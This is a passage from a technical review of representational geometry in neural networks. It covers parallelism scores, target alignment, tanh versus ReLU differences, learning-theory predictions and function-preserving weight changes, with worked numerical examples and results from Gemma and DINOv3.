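3. Let g be the gap in activity between the top two, m the gap between the middle two and h the gap between the bottom two. Up to a factor of 4, the unit's shape part is g − h, its XOR part is g + h and its colour part is g + 2m + h.
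4. The shape part is never larger than either of the others. Other orders only swap the roles of colour and XOR or change signs.

Since this holds for every unit, it holds for the whole layer. The PS of shape can't exceed 0 with either pairing, and target alignment can't exceed 0.577. Noise that is the same in all four clusters doesn't change these limits for condition means. A ReLU layer can reach both limits at once, with a quarter of its units responding to each condition. The four condition means then form the tetrahedron, and a readout can solve the XOR task perfectly from it.

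*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) uses a related argument about ReLU. When one input lies halfway between two others, there is an arrangement that no ReLU layer can have a positive similarity to, whatever its weights.

When δ is above zero, a unit can separate the labels by pointing its weights along e1, where both squares have the same value. Tanh networks did this for every δ above a small threshold, and largely discarded the rest of the input structure. This is a large change, since the inputs have a PS of −0.6 for shape at δ = 0.5. In ReLU networks, target alignment rose gradually with δ, and clear signs of the input structure remained at every value. Nearly all tanh units had weights aligned with the inter-class axis, but some ReLU units kept a preference within a class. The share of these ReLU units fell as δ grew.

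ReLU networks can therefore use more complicated features than a task requires. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) similarly reports that trained ReLU networks tend towards flat decision boundaries when the classes are far apart, but can adopt curved or bent ones even when a flat one would work.

### Noise in training and noise in measurement

Alleman and colleagues next trained networks with noise variances from about 0.125 to 8, for several values of δ. After training, they always measured the hidden layer using inputs with a noise variance of 1.

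Without this precaution, the scores would mix what a network had learned with the noise in its test inputs. Averaging within conditions doesn't fully remove the effect of the noise, because the noise passes through the activation function and the condition means still depend on it. For example, a ReLU unit with a preactivation of −1 outputs 0 without noise, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises its average output to 0.08.

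As training noise increased, the layers of tanh networks switched abruptly from mirroring the labels to keeping the arrangement of the inputs. The switch happened at a higher noise level when δ was larger. The expression for x suggests why. For weights along e1, the difference between squares and circles is proportional to δ, while the effect of the noise is proportional to its standard deviation. When δ is small compared with the noise, individual inputs give the unit little consistent information about the inter-class axis, and the network behaves more as it does at δ = 0.

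Training noise affected ReLU networks much less. A moderate amount raised their target alignment and lowered their input alignment, which made them slightly more like tanh networks. Alleman and colleagues traced this to units that start with a strong preference within a class. These units keep that preference without noise, but some turn towards the inter-class axis when noise is added. At very high noise, target alignment fell again. Alleman and colleagues don't explain this drop, but suspect that the weights pick up directions other than the two they plotted.

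The difference between the activation functions is therefore large when noise is low and the labels are easy to separate, and it shrinks once noise pushes tanh networks past their threshold.

### More labels

With two labels, ReLU units also specialise for another reason. Alleman and colleagues gave the four-cluster network one output for each label, which we can call shape and colour. They again froze the readout, so each unit had a fixed positive, negative or zero weight to each output.

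If a unit has positive weights to both outputs, training on red squares moves its input weights towards them, because red squares should raise both outputs, and training on blue circles moves the weights away from them. For blue squares and red circles, the errors from the two outputs cancel. A tanh unit therefore learns a positive response to red squares, a negative one to blue circles and almost none to the other clusters. A ReLU unit can't respond negatively, so it responds only to red squares.

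About half of the ReLU units had nonzero weights to both outputs, and each of these came to respond most strongly to a single cluster. On their own, they would place the clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, with a PS of 0 for both labels. Tanh units with the same readout weights would place the clusters at the corners of a flat square, with a PS of 1. The specialisation here comes partly from the readout weights, whereas in the one-label task it comes only from the starting input weights.

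The larger random tasks had 8 or 32 inputs and a noise variance of 1. Many arrangements of the inputs have the same alignment with the labels, so for each alignment Alleman and colleagues used the arrangement with the most dimensions and 12 random ones with fewer dimensions. Target alignment always rose more steeply with input-output alignment in tanh networks than in ReLU networks.

The PS also depended on the labels. Labels with many dimensions have a low PS, and tanh networks tend to mirror the labels, which lowers their score. Tanh therefore gives a higher PS than ReLU only on tasks whose labels have a high PS.

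### Deeper networks and photographs

The limits for XOR apply only to the layer whose inputs form a square. That layer's activities no longer form a flat square, so later layers can align more closely with the labels.

Alleman and colleagues tested this in networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers, on tasks with 32 inputs, five labels and an input-output alignment of zero. In the easy version, each label depends on combinations of only two input dimensions. In the hard version, the inputs come from five binary variables and each label depends on a combination of all five, such as whether an even number of them equal 1. Target alignment rose and input alignment fell from layer to layer. The last layer was more target-aligned in tanh networks than in ReLU networks, especially in the hard version.

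They also trained ResNet-18 and a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers to classify images from CIFAR-10 and STL-10 into the merged classes described earlier. The activation function changed all the measures in the same direction as before, though by varying amounts.

This evidence is weaker than that from the four-cluster task because the classifiers made many mistakes. Test accuracy was roughly 0.5 in the small network and 0.6 in ResNet-18, while guessing among five equally common labels would give 0.2. When two networks are often wrong, their scores can differ because they make different mistakes, as well as because they represent the same answers differently. But the agreement across architectures and data sets makes it unlikely that the effect is specific to random clusters.

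### When ReLU layers also mirror the labels

Yang and colleagues later derived a similar difference mathematically, with ReLU networks depending more on the inputs and less on the labels. But Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) found a setting in which the difference in PS disappears (*A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*).

They trained all the weights, including the readout, and added a penalty on large weights. The inputs were unrelated patterns, as in the four-cluster task, and the outputs were the latent variables. In their simulations, the PS approached 1 for ReLU, tanh and several other activation functions. It also stayed close to 1 when the inputs were more aligned with the labels than unrelated patterns are, but it could fall when the inputs were less aligned.

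The penalty probably explains much of the disagreement with Alleman and colleagues. Suppose a ReLU layer must produce an activity of G for both red and blue squares, whose centres are perpendicular and have length one. A single unit that responds to both needs squared input weights that sum to 2G². Two specialised units need the same total, G² each, but they also need two readout weights instead of one. A penalty on all weights therefore favours the shared unit. This saving disappears if the readout is frozen. Even if the readout can learn, a cross-entropy loss without a penalty, which Alleman and colleagues used, doesn't reward the saving.

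Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, also found similar geometry across activation functions with a preference for small weights. They sampled networks that fit the training data from a distribution in which smaller weights are more probable. For 500 perpendicular inputs with random binary labels, linear, sigmoidal (S-shaped) and ReLU layers all had similar kernels.

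The individual units still differed in ways that neither score detects. In the sigmoidal layers a large share of units carried the label, while in the ReLU layers only a few did. Wang and colleagues also found that each ReLU unit responded to one label, while tanh units usually responded to a mixture.

The contrast between tanh and ReLU therefore applies to networks that start from random weights and train in a particular way. It doesn't show that ReLU layers can't mirror the structure of their labels.

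### What to match before comparing networks

A difference in score between two networks is evidence about the activation function only if the other influences on the score are the same. One of these is how much each network has learned, since a network that is still learning may have a lower score for that reason alone. Comparing networks at equal accuracy removes this influence, but comparing them after the same number of training steps may not, because networks with different activation functions can learn at different speeds.

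The tasks should have the same labels and the same input kernel. Matching only the input-output alignment isn't enough, because inputs with the same alignment, such as (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), can differ in PS. If the tasks have to differ, the baseline and the score of an untrained copy show how much of the difference in scores existed before training.

In tanh networks, a small difference in training noise near the threshold can change the scores a lot. When two networks are compared, both should be measured on the same inputs with the same noise, even if they were trained with different amounts of noise. The measurements should also come from the same layer, and either both from before the activation function or both from after it. For ReLU and a close relative of tanh, Yang and colleagues prove under simplifying assumptions that the PS after the activation function is never further from zero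 than the PS before it.

The training procedure must also match, including any penalty on the weights, whether the readout is trained, and the size of the starting weights. Large starting weights can put a tanh unit on the flat part of its curve before training begins. At a preactivation of −3 the slope is only 0.01, so if a unit's preactivation for blue squares starts there, its incoming weights change a hundred times more slowly in response to them than if it had started at zero. Networks with identical settings still differ in their random starting weights, so a comparison needs several networks of each kind and the spread of their scores.

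## What learning theory predicts for the parallelism score

A PS of 0.4 can be lower than expected for one task and higher than expected for another. Yang and colleagues derived the PS to expect given the arrangement of the inputs and labels, and how the score changes during training. Their formulas build on the earlier formula, PS = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = d²/a² compares the strength of the XOR part with the shape part. Inputs and labels are also arrangements of points, so they have their own values of ν, written ν_x and ν_y. Unrelated inputs have ν_x = 1, and labels that report only shape and colour have ν_y = 0.

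### A solvable model

The model is a network with one hidden layer and no activation function. It learns by gradient descent on the squared error, with a penalty on large readout weights but none on the weights into the hidden layer. Yang and colleagues make two assumptions:

- The readout is always the best one for the current hidden layer, as if it learned much faster than the weights below it.
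- The shape, colour and XOR parts are perpendicular to each other in the inputs, in the labels and in the starting hidden layer, and pictures within a condition are interchangeable.

The running example has this symmetry. A wide layer with random initial weights roughly preserves the input kernel, so it has the symmetry whenever the inputs do, and its PS starts near theirs.

Each part of the hidden layer then grows independently of the others. Let λ be the strength of one part in the hidden layer (its squared length, up to a constant), and let x and y be the strengths of the same part in the inputs and the labels. Its growth rate is

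dλ/dt = 2γxyλ / (1 + γλ)²,

where a larger γ means a weaker penalty on the readout. While λ is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the part grows exponentially at the rate 2γxy. Once λ is large, the readout reproduces most of the label with small weights, so little drives further growth. The rate falls to about 2xy/(γλ), and λ then grows only as 2√(xyt/γ).

### The score at the end of training

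Late in training, the XOR part and the shape part both grow with the square root of time, so their ratio settles at the square root of the ratio of their xy values. That ratio is √(ν_x·ν_y), which gives the end-of-training law:

PS = (1 − √(ν_x·ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x·ν_y)).

The starting weights don't appear in it. The table applies the law to several combinations of inputs and labels.

| Inputs | Labels | ν_x | ν_y | Predicted PS of shape |
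|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Shape and colour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unrelated | Shape, colour, and XOR at half size | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Unrelated | One-hot, one class per condition | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warped square (1,1,0.5) | Shape, colour, and XOR at half size | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Flat square (1,1,0) | One-hot | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the labels are the latent variables. The label strength y of the XOR part is zero, so that part stays at its starting strength while the shape part keeps growing, and the PS approaches 1. In the second row, the XOR output takes the values ±0.5, so its squared strength is a quarter of that of shape. The square root of this ratio is 0.5, which gives the hidden layer a PS of (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 1/3, between the inputs' PS of 0 and the labels' PS of 0.6.

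A measured score of 0.6 would therefore be about as expected in the fourth row, low in the first and high in the second. To apply the law to a new data set, one computes the PS of the input condition means and the PS of the labels, then converts each to ν = (1 − PS)/(1 + PS).

The law also predicts a different PS for trained and untrained variables. If shape is the only label, neither the colour part nor the XOR part grows, so the PS of colour stays at its starting value. With unrelated inputs, the model predicts a PS near 1 for shape and near 0 for colour in the same layer.

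Reaching the predicted value can take a long time. With noiseless labels (ν_y = 0), a PS of 0.9 requires the shape part to be 19 times as strong as the XOR part, and a PS of 0.95 requires 39 times. Because late growth follows the square root of time, going from 0.9 to 0.95 takes about three times as long as all the training needed to reach 0.9.

### Why the score can rise and then fall

The ratio of XOR to shape is much smaller during the early exponential stage than at the end. If shape has the larger value of xy, it first grows much larger than XOR, and the PS rises. Shape then reaches the slow stage while XOR is still growing exponentially, so XOR partly catches up and the PS falls to its final value.

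The size of the starting weights affects how high the PS rises. The next table shows the case with unrelated inputs and ν_y = 0.25, where the PS starts at 0 and ends at 0.33. The starting strength is that of the shape part, multiplied by γ.

| Starting strength | Highest PS during training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 |

With small starting weights, the exponential stage lasts longer, so shape has more time to pull ahead. Yang and colleagues prove that the peak score approaches 1 as the starting weights shrink, and that the time spent near 1 grows with the logarithm of 1 over the starting strength. A network's score can therefore stay near 1 for an entire training run even if its eventual value is 0.33. A high score at the end of a run is weak evidence about the eventual value unless the score has stopped changing.

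The early peak depends on the assumption about the readout more than any other part of the theory does. Yang and colleagues compared their model with ordinary training, in which both layers learn at the same rate and the readout starts at zero. The labels were shape, colour and an XOR output scaled to 0.3 times the size of the other two. The model's early peak in PS differed from ordinary training, but the two curves were close later. They conclude that the assumption works for later learning but not for the earliest steps.

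A peak also appeared in a network that departed far from the model's assumptions. Yang and colleagues trained a small convolutional ReLU network on 3dshapes, a collection of computer-drawn scenes, using only scenes with red or blue cubes and spheres. The colours of the floor and walls, the size of the object and its orientation varied at random. The parallelism score for shape rose, then fell and levelled off well below 1.

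They present this plateau as unexplained by earlier theories of perfect parallelism. But the labels in this experiment included an XOR part with ν_y = 0.125, which gave them a PS of only 0.78, so a perfectly parallel hidden layer would have been surprising. The labels of ordinary networks can also have an XOR part that nobody added on purpose, as the one-hot case shows. In next-word prediction, the target is a word sampled from many possible continuations, so its ν_y need not be small either.

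In small residual networks (convolutional networks in which each block adds its output to its input) trained on the same pictures, the highest parallelism score during training fell as the variance of the starting weights increased from 0.03 to 30. This result matches the predicted direction but doesn't test the predicted values.

### Depth

With L hidden layers, the labels count for more and the inputs for less. If every layer amplifies each part by the same factor, the last hidden layer ends with

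ν = ν_x^(1/(L+1)) · ν_y^(L/(L+1)).

For unrelated inputs and ν_y = 0.25, the predicted PS is 0.33 with one hidden layer, 0.43 with two, 0.50 with four and 0.55 with nine. It can't exceed 0.6, the PS of the labels. Adding layers raises the PS only if the labels have a higher PS than the inputs, and lowers it if the inputs have the higher PS.

Within one network, the logarithm of ν changes by equal steps from the inputs to the last hidden layer. In the four-layer example, the theory therefore predicts scores of 0.14, 0.27, 0.39 and 0.50 from first layer to last. The first-layer score of 0.14 would be low for a network with only one hidden layer. If the inputs are unrelated, the first of four layers should score only 0.58 even when the last has reached 0.99.

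In the residual networks, PS again changed in the predicted direction. Yang and colleagues trained networks with 2, 4, 6 and 8 blocks, using 20 random starts for each depth, on labels with ν_y = 0.25. The final PS rose with the number of blocks, and in the eight-block networks it also rose from early to late blocks.

They looked for the same trend in recordings from two visual areas of macaques, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which is further along the visual pathway. The four conditions were pictures of boats, tables, fruits and animals, and the variables were "natural" and "having limbs" (tables count as having limbs). With 88 recording sites from each area, the PS was higher in IT by 0.68 for both variables. A classifier trained in one setting and tested in the other was right 60 to 66 per cent of the time in IT and 37 to 39 per cent in V4. This agrees with the depth prediction,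 though a brain area is not a layer of the model, and four categories give only one pair of coding directions per variable.

### ReLU and erf networks

Yang and colleagues extended the theory to very wide networks with one hidden layer and either erf or leaky ReLU as the activation function. Erf is an S-shaped curve much like tanh. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. Both predictions are for the preactivations, the weighted sums before the activation function.

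Erf networks follow the linear law closely. The difference vanishes when the units stay on the nearly straight part of the erf curve and the readout penalty is weak enough. ReLU networks depend more on their inputs, most clearly when the labels are noiseless. In that case, the linear law gives 1 regardless of ν_x, as long as the inputs contain some shape signal. The table gives the solution of the ReLU equation when shape and colour are equally strong in the inputs and in the labels.

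| ν_x | PS of the inputs | Linear network | ReLU network, preactivations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 or more | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 10 | −0.82 | 1 | −0.50 |

Below ν_x = 1, a ReLU network scores as well as a linear one. Above that threshold, the ReLU network's score drops quickly and eventually becomes negative, even though the labels are perfectly parallel. A leak raises the threshold to 2.25 for a slope of 0.2 and to 9 for a slope of 0.5. The threshold limits the contrast that Alleman and colleagues found between tanh and ReLU networks. When the inputs already favour shape over XOR and the labels are noiseless, the theory predicts no difference in the final preactivations.

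### Before and after the activation function

Applying the activation function can by itself lower the PS, as it does for two ReLU units with preactivations 2s + c and s + 2c.

| Condition | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Blue square | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Red circle | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blue circle | (−3, −3) | (0, 0) |

Before ReLU, the step from circle to square is (4, 2) in both colours, so the PS is 1. After ReLU, the step is (3, 2) in red and (1, 0) in blue, so the PS falls to 0.83. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which removes a different amount from the step in each colour and creates an XOR part.

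Yang and colleagues prove a general version, the attenuation law. In a very wide layer whose preactivations are Gaussian across units, erf and leaky ReLU multiply the PS by a factor between 0 and 1. For example, if shape and colour are equally strong before ReLU and there is no XOR part, their formulas give a PS of 1 before ReLU and 1/(π − 1) ≈ 0.47 after it.

The law depends on the Gaussian assumption. For example, two tanh units with preactivations 3s + 2sc and 3s − 2sc have a PS of 0.38 before tanh and 0.96 after it, because tanh flattens the differences between colours and keeps the difference between shapes. In a very wide layer with the same kernel but Gaussian preactivations, a steep erf would instead lower the PS from 0.38 to 0.25. Random starting weights give Gaussian preactivations, but training can change this, since ReLU units specialise and tanh units can move onto the flat parts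 of their curve. The law is therefore more reliable for a layer near its starting weights than for one that training has changed a lot.

To test the idea in large models, Yang and colleagues removed one activation function at a time. A transformer block contains a small feed-forward network and adds its output to the residual stream, a running sum passed from block to block. The researchers replaced the network's activation function, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), with a linear function. Where the activation function was part of a gate, they used a linear version of the gate instead. They then reran the model and measured the PS in the residual stream just after that block.

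An experiment on DINOv3, Meta's 24-block image model, used 4,000 pictures from the 3dshapes dataset. Removing GELU either raised the parallelism score (PS) of shape or left it unchanged at every block. The unmodified model's PS also increased with depth.

In Gemma 4 E2B, which has 35 blocks, the variables were 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish. Each had 80 word pairs, such as "water" and "agua", and each word pair gave one coding direction. After the last block, PS rose for all 18 language pairs, and the average went from 0.207 to 0.242. A classifier was trained to identify the language on half of the word pairs and tested on the other half. Its average accuracy rose from 94.4 to 95.3 per cent, falling only for the French and Spanish pair, from 85.0 to 83.8 per cent.

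The consistency across language pairs is good evidence that this intervention raises the PS in Gemma. The gain in accuracy is small, at less than one extra correct word per language pair in tests of 80 words. The experiment tests the attenuation law only indirectly. The law compares the two sides of one activation function in an unmodified network, but here the modified model produces a different feed-forward output, which the residual stream mixes with everything earlier blocks added. The law's proof also doesn't cover GELU.

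The unmodified Gemma model also shows that an easily decoded variable can have a low PS. The classifier was right 94 per cent of the time, but the PS was only 0.207, which corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees. The PS was low partly because each coding direction came from a single word pair, with no averaging over inputs.

Whether to measure the score before or after the activation function depends on the question. Preactivations show how the weights into the layer have changed the arrangement, and they are the right place to check the predictions for erf and ReLU networks. The next layer receives the activities after the activation function, so those matter for claims about the network's own readout. Someone looking for a direction that works across conditions should try both, since a probe can read either. With ReLU, the score can be near 0.5 after the activation function even when the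 arrangement before it is perfectly parallel.

### Training on many tasks

Earlier work reached high parallelism by training a network on many labels at once. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, scrambled five continuous latent variables into a sparse input with an effective dimension of about 190. A multilayer network learned between one and fifteen yes-or-no tasks from this input. Each task split the five-dimensional latent space in two along a random flat boundary.

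They measured transfer instead of the PS, training a classifier on one half of the latent space and testing it on the other. With one task, the last hidden layer collapsed to a line. Accuracy on the untrained half passed 90 per cent at eight tasks. A stricter test, which predicted the value of a latent variable and not just its sign, passed an r² of 0.8 at nine. (An r² of 1 would be a perfect prediction.)

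Johnston and Fusi explain the result by counting dimensions. The correct outputs for P such tasks on D latent variables span roughly P or D dimensions, whichever is smaller. Training strengthens the part of the hidden layer that produces these outputs. Beyond D tasks, each new label mostly reuses the dimensions spanned by earlier labels, so the layer comes to represent the latent variables.

But the tasks must follow the latent variables. When the researchers cut the latent space into a grid and gave each cell a random label, networks that learned only these grid tasks did not recover the latent variables. Networks that learned 15 flat-boundary tasks and 45 grid tasks still transferred well. The end-of-training law gives a simple version of this for two binary variables. One shape output and one XOR output give ν_y = 1, but four shape outputs and one XOR output give ν_y = 0.25, because repeated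 labels add to the strength of their shared part.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, turned the condition on the number of tasks into a theorem. Their network receives noisy observations of the latent variables over time and reports, for each task, the probability that the true point lies on one side of a flat boundary. The proof has three steps:

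1. An ideal probability reveals the distance from the best estimate of the point to the boundary. If the estimate has an uncertainty of 0.1, an output of 84 per cent means that it lies 0.1 beyond the boundary.
2. Distances to enough boundaries fix the point, as in triangulation. This requires at least as many tasks as latent variables, and boundaries that face in enough different directions. Ten tasks about shape alone say nothing about colour.
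3. If the output function is S-shaped, like the usual logistic function, undoing it recovers these distances almost exactly, so a linear readout of the hidden layer gives the point.

Noise is necessary. Without it, the ideal outputs are all 0 or 1, and the distances are lost.

The theorem applies to any architecture and training method, because it assumes only that the outputs are correct. It shows that a linear readout can recover the latent variables, but this does not guarantee a high PS. In the tetrahedron, a linear readout can recover shape and colour even though the PS is 0. Vafidis and colleagues also found that trained recurrent networks and transformers transferred well to new regions of the latent space, but this is an experimental result and does not follow from the theorem.

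### The best possible weights

Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every set of weights with the lowest possible loss gives a PS of exactly 1. The proof covers the setting of their simulations, where the labels are the latent variables and a penalty applies to all weights. It also assumes that every combination of labels is equally common, that the penalties are small, and that the single hidden ReLU layer has at least two units per label.

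Four units are enough for shape and colour, one each for squares, circles, red and blue. Changing a circle to a square switches one unit on and another off, and this change is the same in both colours. The result doesn't contradict the 0.47 above, because each of these units depends on a single variable, so ReLU creates no XOR part, whereas Gaussian units mix shape and colour.

The proof applies only when the parts of the input that match the labels are at least as strong as every other part. When shape and colour are equally strong, the condition is ν_x ≤ 1, the same threshold that Yang and colleagues found for ReLU by tracking training over time. Agreement between two different methods makes the threshold more credible. For deep networks, Wang and colleagues show only that a perfectly parallel solution is a local minimum, so a better solution with a lower PS could exist.

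The four results rest on different assumptions and concern different quantities.

| Work | Training | Labels | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Gradient descent over time, ideal readout, penalty on the readout only | Any mix of shape, colour and XOR | The PS for two binary variables |
| Wang and colleagues | Lowest possible loss, penalty on all weights | The latent variables | A PS of 1 for two or more binary variables |
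| Johnston and Fusi | Simulated training | Random flat boundaries, with or without grid tasks | Transfer of classifiers and regressions |
| Vafidis and colleagues | Any, if the outputs are ideal | At least as many flat boundaries as variables | Linear readout of continuous variables |

Where Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both predict a PS of 1, their reasons differ. In the linear model, training never removes the XOR part, and the PS approaches 1 only because the shape part grows much larger. A network trained without a weight penalty can therefore have a PS of 0.95 and still retain a readable XOR signal. When all weights are penalised and the loss is as low as possible, the XOR part is gone, and so is every difference between inputs with the same labels.

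## What the scores can show about the learned function

A high target alignment or PS could support three different claims about a network:

- On the tested inputs, the hidden layer carries the label in a certain format, such as one direction for shape in both colours.
- The network uses that format to produce its output.
- The network computes a certain function.

The scores support only the claim about the hidden layer's format. Both formulas use the hidden activities h and the labels or conditions of the inputs, but not the readout weights V. The output is Vh, so it depends on V as much as on the hidden layer.

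### Same outputs, different scores

A network whose hidden layer has a single unit with activity s and an outgoing weight of 1 has the hidden layer (1,0,0) and the output s. Adding one unit that codes 3c and another that codes 3·s·c, both with an outgoing weight of zero, changes the hidden layer to (1,3,3) but leaves the output the same for every input.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | s | s |
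| Target alignment | 1 | 0.08 |
| PS of shape | 1 | −0.8 |
| CCGP of shape, without noise | 100% | 0% |

This is a function-preserving change of weights, meaning it alters the hidden layer but leaves every output the same. The added units are easy to build when the four inputs are unrelated patterns, because a weighted sum of the pixels can then take any four values. A ReLU unit can't output −3, but one that outputs 6 for red and 0 for blue gives 3c after centring.

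Some changes to a layer can also raise the scores without changing the network's function. Suppose a layer forms the tetrahedron (1,1,1), with one unit each for shape, colour and XOR, and the readout uses only the shape unit. If nine copies replace that unit, each with a ninth of its outgoing weight, the output stays the same but the layer's geometry becomes (3,1,1). This raises target alignment from 0.577 to 0.99 and the PS from 0 to 0.8. With ReLU units, tripling the shape unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weight by three gives the same result without copies.

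### Same scores, different outputs

Networks that compute different functions can also have the same scores. With the two-point layer (1,0,0), a readout weight of 1 gives s, which classifies every shape correctly. A weight of −1 gives −s, which classifies every shape wrongly, and a weight of 0 gives the same output for every input. All three networks have a target alignment of 1 and a PS of 1 for shape, because they have the same hidden layer.

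Richer layers let the readout compute more functions. From the square (1,1,0), one readout gives the shape and another gives the colour. A third detects red squares by testing whether s + c exceeds 1. Retraining only the readout could therefore turn a shape detector into a red-square detector without changing the hidden layer's scores for shape.

### Linear networks

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes all the ways in which a network with one hidden layer and no activation function can solve a task. The network's output is VWx, so the weights affect the training error only through the product VW. Multiplying W by an invertible matrix and V by the inverse of that matrix changes the hidden layer but not the product. Adding unused units also changes the hidden layer without changing the product.

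They divide the solutions with the lowest possible training error into four classes. The "size" of a table here is the sum of its squared entries.

| Solution | What it also minimises | Kernel on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of VW | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activities plus size of V | Unique |
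| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W plus size of V | Unique |

The classes overlap because every minimum weight-norm solution is also a least-squares solution. In the two classes with a unique kernel, the hidden layer can still rotate, but this changes neither score.

To show how free the other two classes are, Braun and colleagues trained a network on 16 items from a hierarchy of living things and objects. They found weights that solved the task even though the items' hidden activities, when plotted, formed the shape of an elephant. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items close together in the hierarchy had similar activity. The minimum weight-norm kernel reflected both the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs.

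In another simulation, the weights drifted at random among solutions to one task. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon failed because it stayed fixed while the hidden layer changed. The network's own outputs stayed correct because its readout changed along with the hidden layer.

### The kernel with the smallest norm

For one of the two unique kernels, target alignment follows from the labels alone. Suppose that the inputs are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), that the labels are centred, and that there are enough hidden units. The minimum representation-norm solution then has the kernel

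K_Z = K_Y^(1/2),

the table with the same eigenvectors as the label kernel and the square roots of its eigenvalues. One can derive it in four steps:

1. Linearly independent inputs let W produce any table of activities Z. The only constraint is that the readout turns these activities into the labels, so ZVᵀ = Y.
2. The singular value decomposition splits Y into perpendicular patterns over the inputs. If a pattern has strength n in the labels, it is an eigenvector of K_Y with eigenvalue n².
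3. If the hidden layer carries this pattern with strength g, the readout needs a weight of n/g. The two together cost g² + n²/g², which is smallest when g² = n.
4. Braun and colleagues prove that the best solution gives each pattern its own perpendicular direction in the hidden layer. The pattern is then an eigenvector of K_Z with eigenvalue g² = n, the square root of n².

Putting this kernel into the formula for target alignment gives

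target alignment = Tr(K_Y^(3/2)) / √(Tr(K_Y) · Tr(K_Y²)).

With one label, K_Y has a single nonzero eigenvalue and the score is exactly 1. If shape takes the values ±3 and colour ±1, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1 (up to a common factor), and the score is (27 + 1)/√(10·82) = 0.98. With two nonzero eigenvalues, the score is at least 0.975 for any ratio between them.

The PS can be much lower than target alignment. If the labels are shape, colour, and XOR scaled by half, target alignment with the three labels is 0.99, but the PS of shape is 0.33, because taking the square root of the label kernel strengthens XOR relative to shape.

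In the minimum weight-norm solution, the inputs matter too. If the shape, colour and XOR parts are perpendicular, and one part has squared strength x in the inputs and y in the labels, its squared strength in the hidden layer is √(xy). This gives the same PS as Yang and colleagues' end-of-training law. For unrelated inputs, the two minimum-norm solutions have the same PS. For inputs shaped like the warped square (1,1,0.5) and the same three labels, the PS is 0.33 with the smallest representation norm and 0.6 with the smallest weight norm. Knowing only that a solution has a low norm is therefore not enough to predict its PS.

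If a network is known to have the minimum representation-norm kernel, the labels already determine its target alignment, so measuring the score adds no information about the network's function. A score that differs from the predicted value shows that the network has a different kernel, but the network may still give the same outputs.

### What pushes a network towards that kernel

Braun and colleagues asked which practical advantages would select one of the unique kernels. Neither better generalisation nor robustness to input noise would do so. The error on new inputs depends only on the product VW, and many hidden layers are compatible with the best VW. Input noise also passes through VW, so all least-squares solutions are equally robust to it, including those with an almost arbitrary kernel.

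Noise in the readout weights V reaches the output multiplied by the hidden activities, and noise in the weights W reaches it multiplied by V. The expected error therefore grows with the size of the activities and of V. With suitably scaled noise, only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this error.

The running example shows how large the effect can be when independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is added to every outgoing weight. For the single-unit layer (1,0,0), the output noise also has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the output's sign is wrong less than once in a million cases. For (1,3,3), the units that contributed nothing to the output before now add noise. The squared length of each representation is 19 instead of 1, so the output noise has a standard deviation of 0.2·√19 ≈ 0.87 and the sign is wrong about 13 per cent of the time.

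Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They started from small random weights, which led to hidden activities grouped by digit. They then changed the networks in several function-preserving ways:

- They rescaled units, with the opposite rescaling of the outgoing weights.
- They added units with outgoing weights of zero.
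- They duplicated units and halved the outgoing weights.
- They changed incoming weights in directions that the training images never vary in. This preserves the outputs on the training images, but not necessarily on others.

With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error. Under weight noise, the first three made the networks deteriorate faster than the originals, though duplication did less harm because the noise averages out over the copies. Under input noise, only the last change did harm.

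Braun and colleagues optimised the weights of a network trained on MNIST until its hidden activities for 1,024 training images, displayed as a table, resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image, but the outputs could change a little. The result therefore shows how much hidden activities can vary among networks with the same classifications, but not among networks with exactly the same outputs. For that case, they also showed that changes preserving the function exactly can remove the digit structure from the kernel.

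Agreement between trained networks is an equally poor guide to their accuracy. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of linear networks on separate noisy samples of one task and derived the correlation between their hidden representations. When signal and noise have equal variance, the correlation is 0.33 with 1.5 training examples per input dimension and 0.05 with 0.1. The standard formula for linear regression gives an error of 2 times the signal variance for the first pair and about 1 times for the second, so the pair that agrees more is less accurate. Simulations of nonlinear networks on real data also showed that stronger alignment need not mean lower error. The measure compares networks with each other, not with labels, so these results apply to target alignment only by analogy.

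### Nonlinear networks

Activation functions limit which changes to a hidden layer preserve the learned function. For example, one generally can't rotate a ReLU layer and undo the rotation in the readout. But *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* by Theiss, Saxe, Braun and Grant shows that considerable freedom remains.

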